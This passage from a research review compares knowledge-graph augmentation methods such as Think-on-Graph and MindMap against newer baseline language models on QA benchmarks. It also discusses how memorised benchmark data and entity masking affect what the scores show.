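The three baseline scores for ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 differ by up to 12.7 points on WebQSP and 16.5 on CWQ. In Sun and colleagues' tests, adding Think-on-Graph to ChatGPT raised its scores by 12.9 and 19.5 points, so a different choice of baseline can remove nearly all of the gain. In El Khatib and Difallah's comparison, Think-on-Graph with a complete graph scored less than a point above GPT-3.5 alone on WebQSP and seven points below it on CWQ.

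Newer models have raised the baseline further. El Khatib and Difallah report that GPT-5.5 scores 74.0 on CWQ with no graph, which is higher than the 67.6 that GPT-4 reached with Think-on-Graph in 2023. A complete graph might still help the newer model.

In a similar comparison of small models in the pilot study, the one-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 scored 52.9 on CommonsenseQA without a graph, higher than the older Llama-2-7B with any of the six graph methods. On the six medical exams, Qwen2.5-7B alone averaged 75.3, about the same as Qwen1.5-7B with MindMap. Replacing the model improved scores as much as adding a graph, even though the graphs may have contained the answers, and it needed no extra calls. Doing both can help further, since a graph raised Qwen2.5-7B's ExplainCPE score by nine points.

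High scores from memory do not show that a model would do as well on private records or recent events. WebQSP has been public since 2016 and CWQ since 2018, so newer models may have seen the questions and answers in training. One of Xiang and Wu's two systems hides the name of the topic entity from the model to stop it from answering from memory. For example, if "Canberra" is replaced with X in "Who is the prime minister of the country whose capital is Canberra?", the model has to get the answer from the retrieved facts. Masking makes these old questions a better test of how well a system uses its graph, but it cannot show whether the model needs the graph when a user gives the name.
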